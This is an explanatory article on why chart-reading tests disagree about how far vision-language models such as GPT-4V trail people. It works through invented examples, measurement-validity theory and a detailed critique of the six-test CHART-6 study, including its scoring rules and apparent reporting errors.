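# Why different tests disagree about how far AI models trail people

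## What a gap between models and people measures, and why one test is not enough

Researchers often judge an AI model by comparing its score on a test with the scores of people who took the same test. They do this for mathematics, visual puzzles, common-sense questions and charts. Charts are a convenient case because psychologists had already developed tests of chart reading for people before anyone gave them to AI models. A vision-language model (an AI model that takes pictures and text as input and answers in text) can answer the same question about the same bar graph as a person. Each question in a test is called an item, which in a chart test means one chart paired with one question.

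The gap is the model's score minus the human score on the same test. Verma, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) gave six chart tests to eight models and computed the gap this way in *Human-centered evaluation of data visualization understanding in vision-language models*. If people get 82 percent of the items right and the model gets 77 percent, the gap is −0.05, where the negative sign means that the model trails.

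A gap such as "five points behind humans at reading charts" depends on the model, the people, the items and the rule for scoring answers, so it isn't a property of the model alone. Changing any one of them can change the gap, even if the other three stay the same. A model can therefore trail people badly on one chart test, match them on another and lead on a third without getting better or worse at anything between tests.

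### An invented example

Suppose a model and a group of people have fixed accuracies on three task types, which differ in what the question asks for. The figures are made up.

| Task type | People | Model | Gap | Items in Test A | Items in Test B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a value | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 50 | 20 |
| Doing arithmetic | 0.70 | 0.80 | +0.10 | 30 | 10 |
| Judging a trend | 0.80 | 0.40 | −0.40 | 20 | 70 |

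Two teams each build a 100-item test of chart reading, and neither makes a mistake. Test A's team thinks of chart reading mostly as looking up numbers, while Test B's team cares about trends. Counting value, arithmetic and trend items in that order, people get 45 + 21 + 16 = 82 right on Test A and the model gets 45 + 24 + 8 = 77, a gap of −0.05. On Test B, people get 18 + 7 + 56 = 81 and the model gets 18 + 8 + 28 = 54, a gap of −0.27. The two human scores are nearly identical, so nobody could tell from them alone that the tests differ. A third team could write 30 value items, 70 arithmetic items and no trend items, and find the model ahead by 0.07.

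The calculation is a weighted average. Write w for the share of items of a given type, m for the model's accuracy on that type and h for people's accuracy. Then

gap = sum over task types of w × (m − h).

The test's designers choose how much weight each task type gets. The gaps for single task types range from −0.40 to +0.10 here, so the overall gap can be anywhere between those two figures, depending on the mix of items.

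Changing the scoring can also reverse the gap, even when the items and answers stay the same. Suppose Test A asks people to type in the values they read, and its designers switch from relaxed accuracy, which accepts a number within 5 percent of the true value, to requiring the exact number. People who judged the height of a bar by eye lose many marks, so human accuracy on value items falls from 0.90 to 0.60, while the model's falls only to 0.80. People now score 30 + 21 + 16 = 67 and the model 40 + 24 + 8 = 72, so the gap goes from −0.05 to +0.05.

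Or suppose Test B offers four options for every item, and its designers correct for lucky guesses by subtracting a third of a point for each wrong answer, the usual deduction with four options. People's score, with 81 right and 19 wrong, drops to 74.7. The model's score, with 54 right and 46 wrong, drops to 38.7, so the gap widens from −0.27 to −0.36.

The gap also depends on which people take the test. The human baseline is the human score together with the people and conditions that produced it. If the group tested gets only 60 percent of the trend items right, Test B's gap under the original scoring shrinks by about half, to −0.13.

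Shifts of this size occur in real data. Verma and colleagues compared GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023, with people on one of their chart tests. The gap was −0.06 when they counted only valid responses (answers in the required form, right or wrong) and −0.26 when they marked invalid responses as incorrect.

### From a score to an ability

People use tests to learn about a broader ability. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford master's thesis, Kearns (2026) gives the example of mathematics. Users and policymakers want to know whether a system can do mathematics, and its score on one mathematics benchmark (a fixed set of questions with answers) is only evidence about that. This evidence can be unreliable for several reasons. The model may have seen the questions during training, the answer key may contain mistakes, and paraphrasing a question or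 changing the names in an arithmetic problem can shift scores drastically. Kearns proposes using many tests, on the grounds that separate measurements should improve the estimate by the law of large numbers.

That works on one condition. Averaging cancels errors that differ from test to test, and does nothing about an error that all the tests have in common. Imagine the gap one would get over every chart question one cares about, and suppose that any single test typically misses that figure by 0.10. Let r be the correlation between the errors of any two tests. The average of n tests then typically misses by

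0.10 × √(1/n + r(n − 1)/n).

If each test has a standard error of 0.1, the average of six tests with unrelated errors (r = 0) has a standard error of about 0.04. With r = 0.5 it is 0.076, and even a thousand tests would only reduce it to 0.071. After the first few tests, having less correlated errors matters much more than having more tests.

### Campbell and Fiske: the trait and the method

Psychologists met this problem with tests of personality and intelligence. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) treated every test as a "trait-method unit", a trait combined with a particular method of measuring it, so the score reflects both. If a child does well on an honesty questionnaire, part of the score may reflect honesty and part may reflect how the child tends to answer questionnaires. A second questionnaire won't separate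 the two, because either could explain why the scores agree.

They proposed measuring several traits, each by several methods, and correlating every measure with every other across the people who took the tests. They illustrated this with made-up numbers for three traits and three methods, which gives nine measures. In their example, trait A measured by method 1 correlates 0.57 with trait A measured by method 2. It correlates 0.51 with trait B measured by method 1, and 0.22 with trait B measured by method 2, where neither the trait nor the method is shared. The rise from 0.22 to 0.51 indicates what a shared method contributes.

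Campbell and Fiske ask four things of such a table:

- Measures of one trait by different methods should correlate well above zero. They call this convergent validity.
- Those correlations should be higher than the ones between measures that share neither trait nor method.
- They should also be higher than the ones between different traits measured the same way.
- The traits should relate to one another in the same pattern whichever method one uses.

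The last three requirements are about discriminant validity. If a test of honesty correlates as strongly with tests of poise as with other tests of honesty, it is a poor test of honesty.

In results that Kelley and Krey published in 1934, the method of measurement mattered far more than the trait. Schoolchildren rated one another's courtesy and honesty, and were also scored on both traits with a word-association test. Peer ratings of courtesy correlated 0.74 with peer ratings of honesty, but only 0.13 with word-association scores for courtesy. In *The Method in Multitrait-Multimethod (MT-MM)*, Fiske (1997) summed up the idea by advising that a researcher should have "measures of his essential variables by more than one method".

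Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, adapted this analysis from people to AI models, using 56 benchmarks and 53 models. For the benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal (whether a model declines harmful requests), they looked at what makes two benchmarks rank the models alike. Sharing a score format, such as multiple choice or free answers that another model grades, predicted a higher correlation about twice as strongly as sharing a concept did (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). Existing benchmarks don't cross concepts and formats evenly, as the 1959 design requires, so this comparison is rougher than the original, but the result agrees with the one from the schoolchildren.

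Scores on different tests can also be related because they all depend on model size. Kearns found that when one extracts a common factor from many benchmark scores, as psychologists do with human test scores, the dominant factor appears to be a proxy for model size. Larger models tend to do better on all kinds of tests, so two chart tests could rank models alike even if neither measures much that is specific to charts. Only a comparison with tests of other abilities would show this.

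Correlations compare how tests order the models, but a gap is a difference in level, which correlations miss. If every model scores 0.20 lower on one test than on another, while people score the same on both, the two tests rank the models identically but their gaps differ by 0.20.

### Landy and colleagues: one hypothesis, many designs

*Crowdsourcing hypothesis tests* (Landy, Jia and colleagues, 2020), an experiment on psychology experiments, is closer to the case of gaps because much of it concerns differences between two groups' averages. It tested five hypotheses about moral judgement, negotiation and implicit attitudes. One was that people trust a negotiator less if they open with an extreme offer. Fifteen research teams took part, up to 13 on any one hypothesis, and each designed short online studies without seeing the others' work. The organisers worded the research questions neutrally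 and did not reveal the direction of the original results, though four teams included people who had devised one of the original studies. Including the five originals, there were 64 sets of materials.

Participants then took one randomly chosen version of the study for each hypothesis. About 7,500 people took part through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and a survey company later supplied roughly as many for a repeat of the whole exercise. Random assignment rules out the usual explanation for conflicting studies, that they drew on different kinds of people.

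For four of the five hypotheses, materials from at least two teams produced statistically significant effects in opposite directions. In the repeat, this happened for three of the five. Even for the hypothesis with the narrowest spread, which was about performance-enhancing drugs in sport, effects ranged from −0.37 to +0.26 standard deviations.

Chance can't explain the differences in results, because effect sizes from the 64 sets of materials correlated 0.92 between the first sample and the second, although they were somewhat smaller the second time. Differences in skill between teams don't explain them either. Which team had written the materials explained practically none of the variation, and the results stayed much the same when Landy and colleagues dropped the 18 designs that outside scientists had rated least informative.

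All five effects from the original studies replicated with their original materials when the organisers combined the two samples, but only two of the five hypotheses held up across the full range of designs. One that failed was the claim that people openly admit to automatic prejudice. The original questionnaire asked whether they "sometimes" have prejudiced gut reactions that they don't feel they can prevent, and on average people agreed, as they had years before. Other teams' questions did not get the same agreement, which repeating the original questionnaire could not have revealed. Landy and colleagues suspect that qualifiers like "sometimes" made it easy to say yes.

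The study included no AI models, and its five hypotheses are too few to show how often such reversals happen. The designs were also probably more alike than usual, because they all had to fit into five minutes online and the organisers recruited the teams from their own networks. A change of sign is more likely when the average effect is near zero, so a model that trails people by 0.40 on average is much less likely to come out ahead on the next test than one that trails by 0.05.

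### What independence adds, and what it leaves out

Tests are independently designed when different people built them for their own purposes. Test makers have habits, such as preferring certain kinds of chart, always using the same answer format, or holding a particular view of what counts as hard. Ten tests from one team will probably share those habits and any flaws that come with them. Tests from teams that worked separately may have just as many flaws, but they are less likely to have the same ones, which means a lower r in the formula for averaging. If a model trails by a similar amount on six tests with different formats, charts and scoring rules, flaws in the tests could explain the gap only if six separate flaws happened to bias the results in the same direction. Verma and colleagues recommend "a diversity of independently designed measures" to find where models need more work.

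Independence between methods is a matter of degree, as Campbell and Fiske pointed out. They discuss test items on mechanical and electrical facts, some in words and some in pictures. Scores on mechanical facts in words correlated 0.61 with scores on mechanical facts in pictures, which looks like decent agreement between two methods. But they also correlated 0.49 with scores on electrical facts in pictures, which differ in both subject and form. Some general competence, perhaps from time spent in a workshop, could explain this. So could features the two forms shared, such as multiple-choice questions, the same IBM answer sheets, and test-takers who differed in how hard they tried and how used they were to tests. Deciding between these explanations would require methods that differ more.

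A suite can have the same problem. It is a set of tests that researchers give to the same models, comparing the scores with human results. Different people may have written the tests, but one team usually runs them all, with one style of prompt and one procedure for extracting the answer from the model's reply. A fault in that procedure affects every gap the suite measures.

Independent tests can also all miss the same part of an ability. Test makers write many questions with one right answer because they are easy to score. It is harder to write an answer key for noticing that a chart is irrelevant, or for working out which of several charts to look at, so six teams might each leave these skills out. The gaps they measure between models and people could then agree closely but reflect only the part of chart reading that all six tests cover, and a seventh test of the same sort wouldn't fix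 this.

### Do unlike tests disagree at all?

Someone could object that tests with different tasks and formats may measure different abilities, in which case their results don't conflict, just as a person's height doesn't conflict with their weight. The physicist Percy Bridgman took a strict version of this position in 1927, holding that a different set of measuring operations meant a different concept, which strictly ought to have its own name. On that view, "the chart-reading gap" is a careless label for several quantities, and nobody should average them.

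Campbell and Fiske replied that tests of the same trait must agree to some extent but need not match completely, and that a researcher with only one method cannot separate the effect of the trait from the effect of the method. They gave three possible explanations for two methods failing to agree: neither method is adequate, one of them measures something else, or the trait is not a single thing. In the last case, the failure can lead to a better concept of the trait.

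Deciding among these explanations takes further evidence. Desai and colleagues note that a low correlation between two reasoning benchmarks could mean that at least one is invalid, or that both are sound but define reasoning differently. They had more evidence about BBQ, a benchmark of social bias. In one BBQ question, the model reads only that Maria and John often go to the gym together, and then has to answer who is strong. The right answer is that one can't tell. A model might answer "John" out of bias or because it reasons poorly, and BBQ's accuracy scores rank models more like reasoning benchmarks do than like other bias benchmarks do. Models that do well on refusal tests tend to do badly on tests of over-refusal (turning down harmless requests), and vice versa. This fits the purpose of the over-refusal tests, whose designers wanted to catch excessive caution, which refusal tests could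 not measure.

The objection is correct about the invented Tests A and B, which don't contradict each other. The model is close to people on Test A, which is mostly look-ups and arithmetic, and far behind them on Test B, which is mostly trends. But Test B's result does rule out the claim that the model reads charts almost as well as people do, which anyone with only Test A's result could have made in good faith. That claim would have badly misled a company that wants the model to spot trends in its sales charts.

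Researchers can sort the items by task type to check whether the mix of items explains why two tests' overall scores differ. If both tests show a gap of −0.40 on trend items, the mix explains the difference. If one shows −0.40 on trend items and the other −0.10, the mix can't fully explain it, and researchers have to look at the charts, the answer format, the scoring and the people tested, preferably changing one at a time.

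## Six chart-reading tests given to the same eight models

When two chart tests show different gaps between models and people, the studies have usually also used different models, prompts and participants, so the cause is hard to find. Verma and colleagues removed part of that uncertainty by using one procedure to give the same eight models six tests, together called CHART-6 (Comparative Human-AI Graphical Reasoning Tests). GPT-4V, the best of the eight overall, trailed people by between 0.06 and 0.58, depending on the test.

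Most of the team are psychologists, and they wanted to know whether vision-language models could serve as scientific models of how people read charts. That required human answers to every test item, so they used existing data for five tests and collected their own for the sixth.

### The six tests

| Test | Items | Answer format | People tested | Items per person | Human answers per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
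| GGR | 13 | 9 numbers, 4 multiple choice | 1,135 | 13 | 1,135 |
| VLAT | 53 | Multiple choice | The same 1,135 | 53 | 1,135 |
| CALVI | 60 | Multiple choice | 497 | 30 | About 166 (misleading charts) or 497 (ordinary charts) |
| HOLF | 384 | Numbers | 531 | 8 | About 11 |
| HOLF-Multi | 216 | Numbers | 1,743 | 8 | About 65 |
| ChartQA-Human | 125 | Numbers | 50 | 25 | 10 |

GGR is named after the initials of Galesic and Garcia-Retamero, who designed it to measure how well the public understands graphs in medical information. In *Graph Literacy* (2011), they tested nationally representative samples of adults in Germany and the United States. The test takes about nine minutes, according to Tufts Medicine's *Graph Literacy Scale*. It has three bar charts, three line charts, a pie chart and an icon array, which shows a proportion as a grid of small symbols. The questions start with reading off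 a value, move on to relating several values, and end with drawing conclusions that go beyond the data shown.

VLAT, the Visualization Literacy Assessment Test, is a broader test that Lee, Kim and Kwon published in 2016. It uses data from news articles and covers 12 graph types, including treemaps, bubble charts and shaded maps. Of its 53 questions, 34 have four options, three have three options and 16 are true or false.

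Both tests use well-made charts. *CALVI* (Ge, Cui and Kay, 2023) is designed to measure whether people can cope with misleading ones. One of the paper's real-world examples is a chart of gun deaths with an upside-down vertical axis that makes deaths seem to fall sharply after a 2005 "Stand Your Ground" law, when they rose. Another is a COVID-19 chart from Georgia's health department that sorted its bars from tallest to shortest, which put the dates out of order and made cases appear to decline. Of CALVI's 60 items, 45 use misleading charts and 15 use ordinary ones. Each person answered all 15 ordinary items and a random 15 of the misleading ones.

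Huey, Oey and colleagues (2023) made the charts and questions in HOLF for *How do communicative goals guide which data visualizations people think are effective?*, in which they asked 398 people which of eight graphs of the same data would be most useful for answering a particular question. A sample question on the study's poster is how much higher drama films are rated than comedies on average. HOLF has eight bar charts for each of eight datasets, and every chart of a dataset comes with the same six questions. Researchers can therefore separate the effect of a chart's layout from the effect of its data, which GGR and VLAT don't allow. HOLF-Multi, which keeps the eight datasets and adds line charts and scatter plots, comes from Huey's doctoral dissertation, *Adaptive Visualization Strategies across Drawings, Diagrams, and Data Visualizations* (2024).

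ChartQA is the only one of the six tests designed to test AI models. Verma and colleagues randomly drew 125 items from the questions with numerical answers in its test set, keeping roughly the same mix of graph types, data sources and question styles. They paid 50 people to answer 25 items each. *CHART-6*, the first version of their paper (May 2025), described all six tests as designed for humans. The October 2026 revision corrects this to five for humans and one for models.

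The human baselines come mostly from people recruited online. The GGR gap compares GPT-4V with 1,135 people in the United States who took GGR and VLAT in one session, in random order, rather than with the national samples of 2011. Most of the other participants also came through Prolific, a website that recruits people for research.

### From a chart to a score

Seven of the eight models had openly available weights, and the other, GPT-4V, was proprietary. The open models ranged in size from Pix2Struct and MatCha, with 0.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), to a version of LLaVA with 34 billion. The two models in each of three pairs shared an architecture and much of their training, so the group was less varied than eight unrelated models would be.

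Each model received the chart as an image, with general instructions and the question, in the format it had seen in training. The multiple-choice instructions stated twice that the answer had to be one of the options. The instructions for numerical questions asked for accuracy and speed and encouraged guessing, but didn't ask for only a single number. This may matter because a reply that contained two numbers could fail the later checks.

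Verma and colleagues gave each model every item ten times, for a total of 8,510 responses per model. Models choose their words partly at random, and two settings control how much. Temperature makes unlikely words more or less probable, and top-p excludes the least likely ones. The researchers tried a range of values on VLAT, then used each model's highest-scoring combination for all six tests.

Many replies were long, and some repeated the whole prompt. A second model, the text version of GPT-4, extracted the answer from each reply. The researchers counted a multiple-choice answer as valid only if it matched one of the options exactly, and a numerical answer only if it was a single number.

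One item asks for the approximate ratio of the price of a sandwich to the total cost of room service in Seattle, with the options 1 to 10, 2 to 10, 4 to 10 and 6 to 10. In the paper's sample responses, two of the eight models gave invalid answers, "2.71875" and "63". The other six each chose one of the options, but none chose 4 to 10, the human answer in the sample.

On GGR, VLAT and CALVI, only exact matches counted as correct. This included GGR's nine numerical items, because GGR was originally scored that way. HOLF, HOLF-Multi and ChartQA-Human used relaxed accuracy, which has a 5 percent tolerance. The same rules applied to people and models.

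The team ran GPT-4V in April and May 2024, and the 2026 revision still reports results for the same eight models. Do, Ta and Wang gave six newer models a 49-item test on scientific visualizations, and the best of them, Google's Gemini, scored above the average of 485 people. The CHART-6 results are too old to show how well current models read charts, but they are useful for seeing how much one model's results can differ across six tests.

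### GPT-4V's gap on each test

The table gives the gap under both ways of treating invalid responses, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets.

| Test | Valid responses only | Invalid responses counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GGR | −0.56 (−0.78 to −0.30) | −0.58 (−0.76 to −0.35) |
| VLAT | −0.12 (−0.26 to 0.01) | −0.12 (−0.25 to 0.01) |
| CALVI | Not stated | −0.37 (−0.50 to −0.23) |
| HOLF | −0.14 (−0.25 to −0.15), doubtful | −0.37 (−0.50 to −0.23), doubtful |
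| HOLF-Multi | −0.07 (−0.16 to −0.02) | −0.14 (−0.19 to −0.09) |
| ChartQA-Human | −0.06 (−0.14 to 0.02) | −0.26 (−0.34 to −0.17) |

GPT-4V trailed people on every test, but a reader who saw only the first column for ChartQA-Human would think it had nearly caught up, and one who saw only GGR would think it could barely read a graph.

The paper describes GPT-4V as approaching human performance on VLAT because the interval for the gap just includes zero. This is weak evidence that the two are equal, since the best estimate is a gap of 0.12 and the data are about as compatible with a gap of 0.25 as with no gap.

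### Three results that look like mistakes

HOLF's second gap and its interval are identical to CALVI's, probably because somebody copied the CALVI figures into the HOLF result. Verma and colleagues obtained the intervals by repeatedly resampling the items, so a test with more items should usually have a narrower interval. VLAT has 53 items and an interval 0.26 wide, while HOLF-Multi has 216 items and an interval 0.10 wide. The shared interval is 0.27 wide, which is plausible for CALVI's 60 items but far too wide for HOLF's 384.

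HOLF's first gap has a different problem. The reported value, −0.14, lies outside its own interval of −0.25 to −0.15, which has a midpoint of −0.20. The text supports the conclusion that GPT-4V trailed people on HOLF, probably by 0.15 or more, but it doesn't support a precise figure under either counting rule.

The third oddity is that counting only valid responses raised the eight models' combined scores by 0.041 on the numerical tests and 0.12 on the multiple-choice tests, yet the paper calls the multiple-choice effect "more modest". Either that wording is wrong or the two numbers were swapped. GPT-4V's results suggest a swap, since excluding invalid responses changes its gap by 0.20 on ChartQA-Human but hardly at all on GGR and VLAT. However, the interval around 0.041 is much narrower than the one around 0.12, as expected if 0.041 belongs to the numerical tests, which have 725 items against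 126 for the multiple-choice tests. Weaker models could also have had many multiple-choice answers ruled invalid, for replies such as "63" to a question about a ratio. The wording is therefore more likely to be the mistake. If so, invalid answers lowered GPT-4V's scores most on a different type of test than they did for the average model.

All three problems are in both the 2025 version and the 2026 revision. They don't affect the contrast between GGR and ChartQA-Human, but they make the HOLF figures unreliable for ranking the tests.

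### What to do with an invalid answer

Every model gave some invalid responses. Over all items, MatCha gave valid responses 83 percent of the time and the largest LLaVA 32 percent. Verma and colleagues report both counts because an invalid response could reflect a limitation of either the model or the way they tested it.

The choice matters most for GPT-4V on ChartQA-Human, where the gap is −0.26 if invalid responses are marked wrong and −0.06 otherwise. Marking them wrong can't lower a score by more than the share of responses that were invalid, so if the human score is about the same in both counts, at least a fifth of GPT-4V's responses must have been invalid. A company whose software expects one number from each chart should use −0.26, because its software couldn't use the invalid responses. A psychologist who wants to know whether the model understood the chart would want to read those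 responses first. If most of them contain the right value next to a second number, −0.06 is closer to the truth, and if most are refusals or confused, −0.26 is.

Counting only valid responses can also change which items are compared, because an item drops out if the model never answers it validly. On valid responses alone, the best model on CALVI was Pix2Struct, which has only 0.3 billion parameters, with a gap of −0.23. It trailed people by 0.42 on the ordinary charts but by just 0.01 on the misleading ones. This is probably because misleading charts fool many people, as CALVI's designers intended, so human accuracy drops towards the level of a model that is often guessing. It would be surprising if such a small model saw through misleading charts as well as people do while failing on ordinary ones. The near-tie is also very uncertain, with an interval from −0.28 to 0.22. When the researchers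 counted invalid responses as wrong, GPT-4V came first on CALVI and on all the other tests.

The counting rule also affects one of the paper's main conclusions. Verma and colleagues write that the gap is especially large on tests designed for people. When only valid responses are counted, GPT-4V's results fit this conclusion, because its smallest gap is on ChartQA-Human, the test designed for models. When invalid responses are counted as wrong, its gap on ChartQA-Human is about twice as large as on VLAT or HOLF-Multi, which both come from research on people. GGR and CALVI fit the conclusion under this second rule, but the overall pattern is less clear than the statement suggests.

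### Why GGR is so far from VLAT

The most informative comparison in CHART-6 is between GGR and VLAT, because the same people took both, usually within the hour, and the same model took both with the same settings. Differences between groups of people therefore can't explain why the gap is −0.58 on one test and −0.12 on the other.

GGR's short length makes the size of its gap uncertain but does not explain why the gap is larger than VLAT's. GGR has 13 items, so each is worth 0.077, which is more than GPT-4V's whole gap on HOLF-Multi when only valid responses count. Choosing a few different items could change the result considerably, and the interval is wide as a result, from −0.76 to −0.35. But even the smallest gap in that interval, −0.35, is worse than the largest in VLAT's, −0.25.

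The answer format explains more of the disagreement between the tests. Someone who guessed at random on VLAT would get a quarter of the four-option items right, a third of the three-option items and half of the true-or-false items. That comes to 17.5 out of 53, or 33 percent. Random guesses at GGR's nine numerical items would almost never be right.

*Evaluating human and machine understanding of data visualizations* (Verma, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2024), an earlier conference paper from the same team, shows the effect in real models. It reports scores for four models on GGR, VLAT and HOLF. The three weaker models averaged 0.32 on VLAT, which is what guessing would produce, and 0.05 on GGR. People with less mathematical training scored about 0.75 on VLAT and 0.78 on GGR. The weaker models therefore trailed them by 0.43 on VLAT and 0.73 on GGR, although they showed little sign of being able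 to read the charts in either test.

For a model that knows some answers and guesses the rest, guessing shrinks the gap in proportion. If c is the chance of a lucky guess, and people also guess whenever they don't know, then

measured gap = (1 − c) × gap in the share of answers known.

With c = 0.33, GPT-4V's VLAT gap of −0.12 corresponds to a gap of about −0.18 in answers known. This is still far from −0.58, so guessing explains only part of the difference for GPT-4V.

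Exact scoring is the other large difference. Over 13 items, a gap of −0.58 means GPT-4V got about 7.5 fewer right than people did. If it trailed by 0.12 on the four multiple-choice items, as on VLAT, those would account for only half an item. The other seven would have to come from the nine numerical items, a gap of −0.78. GPT-4V could then have got at most 22 percent of those numbers exactly right, even if people got all of them.

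The conclusion doesn't depend on what that calculation assumes about the four multiple-choice items. Even if people had got all four right and GPT-4V none, the gap on the numerical items would be −0.39. On HOLF-Multi and ChartQA-Human, which accept answers within 5 percent, the gaps were −0.14 and −0.26, calculated the same way.

The evidence is mixed on whether GPT-4V read GGR's charts nearly right and lost marks because the scoring rule was strict. A 5 percent tolerance is also fairly tight, since for a true value of 25 it accepts only answers between 23.75 and 26.25. In the 2024 paper, GPT-4V's median error on HOLF's bar charts was 9 percent of the vertical axis's range. On an axis from 0 to 100, that is an error of nine points, which would be marked wrong under either rule for any bar. GGR's charts are different, and GPT-4V may have read them more accurately. Rescoring the nine numerical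 items with the 5 percent tolerance would show how much the strict rule affected the scores, and would need no new answers from people or models.

Tuning could also have raised the models' scores on VLAT, because each model's settings were chosen for that test and not for the others. The effect on GPT-4V was probably small. In 2024, with a different temperature and top-p, it scored 0.62 on VLAT and trailed people with less mathematical training by 0.13. After the tuning, it trailed the whole group by 0.12. The comparison is imperfect, because the team had also looked for settings that worked well in 2024, but it doesn't suggest that tuning added the tens of points it would have to contribute.

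VLAT and GGR also differ in the graphs they use, beyond format, scoring and tuning. Of the two, only VLAT has treemaps and maps, and only GGR has an icon array. GPT-4V's gap varied with the graph and the task, so the mix of items must account for some of the difference between the two tests' results.

### What changed between the 2024 and 2025 results

The 2024 paper used the same version of GPT-4V as CHART-6 and the same human data for its three tests, but several of its methods differed. It is the closest available study to a partial repeat of CHART-6.

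Verma and colleagues divided their human baseline into people who had taken algebra, calculus and statistics at high school and people who had taken only one or two of them. GPT-4V did worse than the less-trained group on all three tests, so its lag didn't depend on comparing it with people who were unusually good at mathematics. However, everyone in the less-trained group had taken at least one of the courses.

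The paper also compared the exact prompt that people had seen with a version that had small additions to match each model's training, such as the word "Question:" at the start. Across all the models, the additions raised the share of replies that contained any text from 80 to nearly 100 percent. With the original wording, one LLaVA model returned text only 24 percent of the time. Giving models and people identical instructions would not have made the comparison fairer, because the results would have mainly reflected whether a model recognised the format. CHART-6 used only the adapted prompts.

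On HOLF, the 2024 paper measured each answer's error as a share of the vertical axis rather than using relaxed accuracy. GPT-4V's median error was 0.09, compared with about 0.05 for the less-trained group and 0.3 for the other models. The two measures can rate the same mistake differently. On an axis from 0 to 100, reading a bar of 10 as 12 is an error of only 2 percent of the axis, but relaxed accuracy marks it wrong because it is 20 percent of the true value. Reading a bar of 80 as 83 is a larger error on the axis, at 3 percent, but relaxed accuracy marks it correct because it is under 4 percent of the true value. A test with many short bars will therefore look much harder under relaxed accuracy.

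The rule for which numerical answers were valid also changed. In 2024, if a model answered "3.1 or 4.1", the researchers used the number closer to the correct answer, which is generous to a model that hedges. In CHART-6, such an answer is invalid.

This may be why the gap on GGR grew. In 2024, GPT-4V scored 0.34 on GGR, 0.44 behind the less-trained group. In CHART-6 it was 0.56 behind people as a whole, counting valid responses only. Including people with more training should widen the gap somewhat, but probably not by that much. If GPT-4V had scored 0.34 again, people as a whole would have needed to average 0.90. The less-trained group averaged 0.78 and made up about 42 percent of the people in the two groups, so the better-trained group would have needed to average about 0.99. GPT-4V's score more likely fell, even though the model and the questions were the same. The stricter rule and the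 new sampling settings are both possible causes, but the published results don't separate their effects.

### Fewer than six separate designs

The argument for using several tests depends on their having different flaws. GGR, VLAT, CALVI and ChartQA come from four separate teams, but HOLF and HOLF-Multi share the same eight datasets and numerical format. Huey worked on both, as did Judith Fan, the senior researcher on CHART-6, who co-wrote the 2023 HOLF study and co-chaired Huey's dissertation committee. It is not improper for a laboratory to use its own tests, but a flaw in those datasets or in the way the laboratory writes questions would affect both HOLF tests, so for ruling out shared flaws, CHART-6 is closer to five designs than six.

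The two related tests are also by far the longest, and between them they supply 600 of the 851 items. This affects any figure that pools the items. Averaging GPT-4V's gaps on valid responses over the five tests with a stated value, with each test counting equally, gives −0.19. Giving each item equal weight gives −0.11, because HOLF and HOLF-Multi then dominate and GGR almost disappears. (HOLF's doubtful −0.14 is in both averages. Using −0.20 instead would make them −0.20 and −0.14.)

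Sorting the items by type of graph shows the same imbalance. All 384 HOLF items use bar charts based on eight datasets, so CHART-6's results on reading numbers from bar charts depend heavily on how one laboratory drew the charts.

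## How the gap changes with the graph and the task

A test's overall gap doesn't show which graphs or questions produced it, so Verma and colleagues also grouped the CHART-6 items by graph type and by task type, regardless of which test they came from. They then compared GPT-4V with people within each group. The gap varied with both graph type and task type, and GPT-4V did better than people on a few graph types. But some graph types appear in only one of the six tests, so an apparent effect of graph type may come from that test's answer format or scoring.

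### Three task types for six tests

Sorting by graph type is fairly easy because the types, such as pie charts, are the same across tests. Task types are harder to compare because each team used its own names for them. Verma and colleagues defined three common types. Value identification means finding one value in the chart, such as the highest. Arithmetic computation means doing a simple calculation with several values, such as averaging two of them. Statistical inference means estimating something the chart doesn't show directly, such as how strong a trend is or whether the points form clusters.

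The table shows how the 2025 version of the paper sorted the tests' own categories. It leaves out ChartQA-Human, which has none.

| Test | Counted as value identification | Counted as arithmetic computation | Counted as statistical inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| HOLF | Reading a value | Comparing values, finding a range | None |
| HOLF-Multi | Reading a value | Comparing values | Predicting a trend |
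| VLAT | Reading a value, finding an extremum, finding a range | Comparing values | Judging correlations and trends, describing a distribution, spotting anomalies, spotting clusters |
| CALVI | Reading a value | Comparing values | Judging correlations and trends, finding an extremum, making predictions, combining values |
| GGR | Reading the data | Reading between the data | Reading beyond the data |

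Questions about an extremum (a largest or smallest value) count as value identification in VLAT but as statistical inference in CALVI, although they have the same name in both. The 2026 revision moved CALVI's extremum questions to value identification, which fits the definition better because finding the highest value is the paper's own example of that type. The change affects only some of CALVI's 60 items. It matters more for statistical inference than for value identification, because HOLF contributes no items to the first and many to the second.

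Range questions also appear in two categories, value identification for VLAT and arithmetic for HOLF. This may be deliberate, since one can give a range as either two values read off the chart or the difference between them.

### Testing whether the gap varies

Any two groups of items will show slightly different gaps by chance. To test whether the differences between graph types were larger than chance would produce, Verma and colleagues fitted two equations to the scores on individual items. In the first, graph types can differ in difficulty, but GPT-4V trails people by the same amount on all of them. In the second, the gap can also differ between graph types, which statisticians call an interaction between graph type and who is answering. Both also allow for some items being easier or harder than others of the same type.

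The second equation always fits at least as well as the first, because it is more flexible. The chi-square statistic measures how much better it fits. If the gap were the same for every graph type, chi-square would on average equal the number of extra quantities that the second equation estimates. CHART-6 has 13 graph types, so the second equation estimates 12 extra quantities, and chi-square was 23.99. A value that high would occur by chance 2 percent of the time (p = 0.020). For the three task types, the second equation estimates two extra quantities, and chi-square was 21.29. A value that high would occur by chance about once in 40,000.

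The evidence that the gap depends on the task is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it depends on the graph. The result for graphs is probably also weaker than its p-value suggests, because the calculation treats items as independent. VLAT has only one chart of each type and asks several questions about it, so GPT-4V may get several items wrong by misreading one axis.

### Where GPT-4V trailed and where it led

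People did better than GPT-4V on all three task types and on most graph types. The gap was among the largest for stacked bar charts and icon arrays. GPT-4V scored higher than people on stacked area and bubble charts in the multiple-choice tests, and on pie charts in the tests with numerical answers.

Models' lead on pie charts may have little to do with judging the size of a slice. Among the numerical tests, only ChartQA-Human has pie charts. In *EncQA*, Mukherjee, Ren and colleagues (2025) classified the 1,250 human-written questions in ChartQA's test set and found that 81 percent could be answered from text printed on the chart. If the slices are labeled with their percentages, a model only has to find the right label. People can read labels too, so in that case they must have lost marks through slips or in later steps of the question.

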